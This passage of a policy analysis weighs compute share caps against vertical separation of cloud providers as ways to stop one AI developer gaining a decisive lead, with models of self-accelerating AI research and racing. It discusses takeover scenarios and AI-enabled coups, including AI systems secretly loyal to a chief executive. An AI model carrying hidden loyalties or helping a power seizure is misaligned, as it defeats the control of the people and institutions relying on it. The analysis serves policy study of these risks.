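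Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership couldn't match American or Chinese spending soon and would have to bet on better methods. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this count includes people who left their home countries long ago and may not want to return. Even without reaching the frontier, the partnership could give its members some bargaining power and a fallback if a foreign supplier cut them off.

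That fallback assumes continued access to American chips, and the US government has changed its export rules several times since the beginning of 2025. Members would also have to agree on where to put the data centres and who may use the models, and the need for such agreement has slowed other multinational projects. A partnership like this would add a competitor without reducing anyone else's compute, so it isn't a substitute for a limit on the leader.

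### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four measures, starting from the fact that countries need advanced chips and only a few suppliers can provide them. First, each government would make companies in its country report and assess large training runs. Second, an international agency modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would check these national systems. Third, a Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries that passed the check import the most advanced chips. Fourth, the United States and its allies would run a joint public-private project to train frontier models.

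Chip access is a stronger incentive to join than any nuclear diplomats have had to offer. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. For most countries, refusing to join would mean giving up frontier AI. China is the exception because it already has a growing chip industry and its government has been discouraging Nvidia purchases. The scheme could therefore bind dozens of countries that are far from a decisive lead while leaving out the United States' main rival.

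Belfield also assumes that frontier AI will keep requiring huge amounts of compute in a few large data centres. He acknowledges that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms became far more efficient or developers learned to spread training over many sites. Building the institutions could also take years or decades.

The joint project would let allies share control of compute while the compute stayed concentrated. Belfield argues that it would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or one country. Those advantages depend on the allies having a real veto. If the data centres were in the United States and American companies ran them, the US government might be able to exclude its partners whenever it liked. Like MAGIC, the international body that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, the project could also exceed a share cap, unless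 the cap counted each member's part separately.

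## Which tool would better stop one actor from gaining a decisive lead?

A share cap would block more routes to a decisive lead than vertical separation would. Separation is effective against a company that keeps its own chips from everyone else, but it lets a developer rent as much compute as it can pay for. The cap also has a serious weakness. If AI systems take over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next, a developer with a quarter of the world's compute could still pull far ahead, though it would take longer.

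### Five routes to a decisive lead

| Route | What separation does | What a 25% share cap does |
|---|---|---|
| An integrated owner keeps its chips for itself | Removes its models, and with them the motive | Lets it use up to a quarter of all compute |
| A renting developer outgrows all others | Nothing | Stops its share at a quarter |
| Several capped developers join forces | Nothing | Blocks an open merger, but can miss a hidden alliance |
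| A capped developer makes a sudden gain in algorithms | Nothing | Limits the compute to which the gain applies |
| AI research speeds itself up inside one developer | Very little | Slows the leader and keeps rivals closer |

Google is in the best position to keep its chips for itself. It owns about a quarter of the world's compute, while DeepMind uses about a tenth. If Google stopped renting out chips and gave them all to DeepMind, DeepMind would have about two and a half times as much compute as it does now, and Anthropic would lose part of its supply. At recent rates of progress, that would put DeepMind about four months ahead of a developer with 11 percent of the world's compute. A 25 percent cap would allow this. Separation would prevent it, because Gemini's new owner would have to bid for chips against other developers. But if the law exempted private clouds, as Ramzanali's bill does,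 Meta could still devote all its chips to its own models.

Vertical separation would not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from outgrowing everyone else. It might help them, since a cloud company without its own models has no reason to hold chips back. The cap would limit each of them to 25 percent of compute, a share OpenAI would reach in late 2028 if its recent growth continued.

Two developers at the cap could together control half of the world's compute. Vertical separation would let them merge. The cap would forbid the merger, but they might secretly run one research project across both companies. A government could also order its developers to pool their chips. It would do so openly and could change the law to make the pool legal.

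Neither tool prevents a breakthrough in algorithms, but a cap limits how much a developer can do with one. Suppose a developer with a share c of the world's compute makes its methods m times as efficient as everyone else's. Its effective compute is greater than that of all its rivals combined if

m > (1 − c) ÷ c

If a developer has half the world's compute, any efficiency gain over its rivals gives it more effective compute than all of them combined. A developer with 25 percent needs more than a threefold gain, and one with 10 percent more than a ninefold gain. Efficiency has probably been growing three- to tenfold a year, so a 25 percent cap protects only against gains smaller than about one year's normal progress. Rivals would start copying the breakthrough, as they copied OpenAI's reasoning models within months, but only if the developer released something they could learn from.

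### When AI research speeds itself up

Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a period in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without any new chips. A small model can show what a cap would do in that case:

yearly growth rate of efficiency = a × k × S^f

Here S is the efficiency of a developer's methods relative to the start, and k is its compute, measured in units of 25 percent of the world total. More efficient methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, so the number at work is proportional to k × S. Additional researchers speed up progress, but ideas also get harder to find, and the exponent f measures the net effect. Progress accelerates if f is above zero and slows down if it is below zero.

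The feedback depends on two quantities:

f = w − 1 ÷ r

The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The weight w is the importance of AI researchers compared with the compute they need for experiments. Setting w to 1 assumes that a shortage of experiments never holds the researchers back.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r. The lowest central estimate, from computer chess, is 0.83, which gives weak feedback (f = −0.20). An estimate from language models is 1.89, which gives strong feedback (f = 0.47).

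The other assumptions are simple. AI already does all the research, and nobody adds compute. The leader has 50 percent of the world's compute without a cap and 25 percent with one, and its largest rival has 20 percent either way. Both start with equally good methods and keep their discoveries secret. A developer with 25 percent begins by tripling its efficiency each year, so a is ln 3, or about 1.1. After t years, a developer's efficiency is

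S(t) = (1 − f × a × k × t)^(−1 ÷ f)

The table shows how many times each developer has multiplied its efficiency.

| Feedback | Time | Leader without a cap | Leader with a 25% cap | Rival with 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 months | 5.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Weak | 22 months | 19 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Strong | 11 months | 510 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Strong | 22 months | No finite value | 510 | 20 |

The cap works well when feedback is weak. After 22 months, the leader's methods are only about 1.3 times as efficient as the rival's, compared with nearly five times without the cap.

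With strong feedback, the cap delays the leader's 510-fold gain by 11 months. After 22 months, the rival has improved its methods 20-fold, but the leader is still 25 times as efficient and its advantage is growing. Without a cap, the formula gives the leader infinite efficiency after about 11.6 months. Physical limits would stop it before then, so the exact numbers mean little, but the cap clearly shortens the time the rival needs to catch up. The rival would reach the same point about 17 months after an uncapped leader and about six months after a capped one.

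Equal compute wouldn't remove a head start either. If the rival also had 25 percent of the compute but began three months later, its efficiency would have grown 37-fold by the time the leader's had grown 510-fold.

The cap would probably help less than it does in the model, where doubling compute doubles the speed of research. Many researchers working in parallel may duplicate one another's work. If speed grew only with the square root of compute, the rival would need about 1.6 times as long as an uncapped leader to reach any given level, and 1.1 times as long as a capped one, compared with 2.5 and 1.25 times in the model.

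Separation doesn't change any number in the table, because the leader can rent the same compute it used to own. An independent supplier could switch off the chips, but it would first have to notice that the developer had moved them from serving customers to AI research.

### Does compute hold back the acceleration?

Nobody knows which rows of the table are closer to the truth. Tadepalli's estimate of r is 1.07, almost exactly on the border between slowing down and speeding up, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to become able to do more kinds of research tasks and each chip to support more and more AI researchers. Without the first, the tasks that still need humans hold up progress, and without the second, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more work. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns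 against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion.

Tadepalli counts the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute they need for experiments. Sceptics think this is the real obstacle, since even brilliant researchers have to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this argument with a standard economic formula in which compute and research labour can only partly replace each other. If compute stays fixed, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can't speed up progress by more than

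maximum speed-up = 2^(1 ÷ b)

where b measures how much the work suffers when compute is scarce. In American manufacturing, b is about 0.4 for labour and physical capital, which would limit AI progress to about six times today's speed. Forethought thinks b is probably below 0.2 for AI research, which would allow progress at least 32 times as fast. AI researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the failures early. The largest training runs have also grown faster than the world's compute for ten years, so developers can run fewer experiments of nearly that size, yet progress hasn't slowed. Forethought puts the chance that effective training compute grows 100,000-fold within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 percent.

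In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily staff and compute replace each other in AI research. They used data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute directly, the two replaced each other easily, with an elasticity of 2.58 (anything above 1 makes an intelligence explosion possible). When they instead counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, the elasticity was about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The data are too limited to decide between these results, because they had only 27 observations and assumed that research always took a third as much compute as training.

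Giving researchers less weight is enough to turn strong feedback into weak feedback. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in research, which cuts the returns about threefold and puts them below 1. In the small model, this lowers w from 1 to one-third, and the strong case's f falls from 0.47 to −0.20, the same as in the weak case. A share cap can therefore achieve more the stronger the sceptics' argument that research depends on compute.

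A milder acceleration could still matter. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that if AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. If three years of progress took one year, a four-month lead would be equivalent to a one-year lead at the old pace.

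### How short a lead can be decisive?

Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a lead of a few months might be enough. He inferred from military history that at several points in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, the necessary lead shrinks from 30 years to between three years and about four months.

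One project could get that far ahead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones, even if it made fewer discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo expected leaks to remain about as common as they are now, which would give rivals little chance to catch up in such a short time. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed another four years to build its first bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more, even if AI progress was gradual.

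A few months later, Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* identified a mistake in the argument, which was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When two cars speed up on the same slip road, three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays the same. If most new ideas come from public research, which helps both projects, the gap in time even shrinks as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo concluded that this makes a decisive lead less likely when many developers share in the progress.

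Even with the correction, one developer could still become dominant. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage. If a developer's share of research matched its share of compute, a 25 percent cap would keep it only five percentage points below that level. A developer at the cap could also lead a rival with 10 percent of the world's compute by three to four and a half months, about the shortest lead Kokotajlo considered sufficient.

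The historical comparison is the weakest part of Kokotajlo's case. A country 30 years ahead had factories, trained crews and thousands of finished weapons, while a developer four months ahead has better software but would still have to build the drones or ships. A short lead seems more dangerous where software is enough, as in cyberattacks or in taking over a government from within.

Paul Christiano accepted that a major state could pull ahead and win a war easily, but thought this much less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the US government, because it could gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop this idea in the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who wanted to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials willing to help them,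 but AI systems could do much of that work instead. The report warns about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

A share cap helps only with exclusive access, and only partly. If an army relied on AI from a developer with 10 percent of the world's compute, and that AI secretly obeyed the developer's chief executive, the developer's small share would not protect the army. The army would need auditors who could find the hidden loyalty, and would be safer if it bought from several suppliers.

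### Would a clear leader be safer?

Spreading compute more evenly could make AI more dangerous. Closely matched developers have a reason to hurry and neglect safety, while a developer with a long lead has time to stop and check its models. Having more developers also means there are more places from which somebody could steal a dangerous model.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about racing into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, there is a 60 percent chance of disaster. The teams also have a level of "enmity", from 0 if they don't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success seems as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know one another's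 capabilities, the winner chooses

safety = its lead in capability ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.4 ahead accepts a 60 percent risk of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.2, it accepts 80 percent. A share cap shrinks the lead on purpose, so in this model it makes a disaster more likely.

Additional teams also raise the risk by making close races more common. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk is 67 percent with two teams and 80 percent with four. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 42 and 61 percent, so four teams at half the maximum enmity are safer than two at the maximum.

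Knowing more about rivals can also increase the risk. In the model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The regulator behind a share cap would have to count everyone's chips, and if it published the counts, developers could see how close their rivals were. Publishing only the world total could reduce this problem. More teams generally raise the risk, but they can lower it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that has no need to do so.

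Role-playing games give some support to the worry about races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. Several teams often developed transformative AI at the same time. Companies told governments that safety mattered and then often neglected it internally, and players very often stole models or algorithms. A clear lead was also dangerous, because the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. These are the organisers' impressions of people playing a game, so they are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely it is.

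The racing model leaves out the harm that a share cap is meant to prevent. In the model, any AI project that avoids an accident is a success, even if the winner then uses its AI to rule everyone else. Someone who fears domination as much as accidents can't judge a cap from the accident risk alone.

A leader that is able to pause may still choose not to. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He argued that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic had the top-ranked model two months later, but the only steps it has promised to take on its own are to admit outside evaluators and to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next. Amodei says that some of the coordination needed to slow the whole industry is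 legally difficult without government support. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for restraint. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions".

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme alternative to a cap, in which the United States and its allies merge their projects to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Pooling compute might increase their lead over China and give them time to pause. But China might pool its own compute in response, and a government that had merged its companies to win would find it hard to slow down. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also shrink the lead.

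The effect on theft is just as uncertain. A single project has fewer security systems to defend and can get more help from the government, but it is a more valuable target and may attract serious attacks sooner. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because rivals examine one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible. Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power, but Forethought stresses that it is very unsure.

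A cap on each company's share of compute could avoid some of this dilemma. It would make American developers more equal without reducing the national total, so the United States would keep the same lead over China. The developers would have more reason to race one another, but Congress could require them all to meet the same safety standards, which it cannot do for developers in China. To address the race between the two countries, "AI 2040", a recent plan by Kokotajlo and others that Lawfare discussed with him, proposes that they make their AI research highly transparent to each other.

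### Combining the tools

Separation and a share cap would work better together than either would alone. Separation would stop Google from withdrawing its chips from other developers, and the cap would stop one large customer from renting all of them. A cap also depends on other capable companies using the compute that the leaders are not allowed to have, and independent cloud companies would have a strong incentive to find such customers. Their reports on how much compute each developer rents would also be more trustworthy than developers' own reports.

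If both laws were adopted, a separation law that requires clouds to treat all customers equally would have to let them refuse a developer that has reached its compute cap. The separation law should also cover private clouds, or at least not give companies a reason to stop renting out chips, as SpaceX might have done with Colossus 1.

Even together, the tools could fail to stop a capped developer from gaining a decisive lead if it made a breakthrough or its AI research sped itself up. Forethought suggests limiting the lead directly, by making the leader sell its competitors the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained with at least ten times less effective compute than its best one. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the rule allows a lead of about 11 months, so it would hardly affect today's leaders. It would become much stricter if progress accelerated.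 In the small model with strong feedback, the uncapped leader is about 180 times as efficient as its rival after 11 months, and the rule would have forced it to share models long before then.

Selling weights makes theft more likely, because thieves could target every buyer. The rule would also work only if outsiders knew about models that the leader uses only internally. Forethought's milder alternative is to make the leader offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Competitors could then use the models and learn from their answers, but the leader would keep the weights.

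If a government could adopt only one of the two main tools to prevent a decisive lead, it should choose the share cap. A separation law would not limit how much compute one developer can use, and conduct rules or supply contracts could achieve some of what separation would.

### Could either tool take effect in time?

A 25 percent cap on compute use would be easiest to introduce now, because no company would have to give up any chips. Separation would require Google, Amazon and Microsoft to sell or spin off large businesses, and lawsuits could delay that for years.

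Congress is not considering either law. If it passed a share cap at the end of 2027 and a regulator spent a year preparing to count chips, the cap would take effect just as OpenAI, at its recent rate of growth, reached 25 percent. After any serious delay, the regulator would have to ask the largest developer to shrink. The cable cap is a discouraging precedent, because Congress ordered it in 1992 but the FCC suspended enforcement until 2000.

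The schedule would probably be too slow for an acceleration that has already begun. In the small model with strong feedback, a leader with half the world's compute becomes impossible to catch in less than a year, and the regulator would have spent that time preparing. Nobody has half the world's compute today, and AI doesn't yet do all the research, so there should be more time. But a government that waits for clear evidence of strong feedback will have very little time left.

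Congress could save a year by making the cap apply from the day the law passes. Developers and cloud companies already know how many chips they use or rent out, so the regulator could start with their reports, punish false ones heavily, and send inspectors later. As long as nobody is near 25 percent, errors in the first counts would do little harm.
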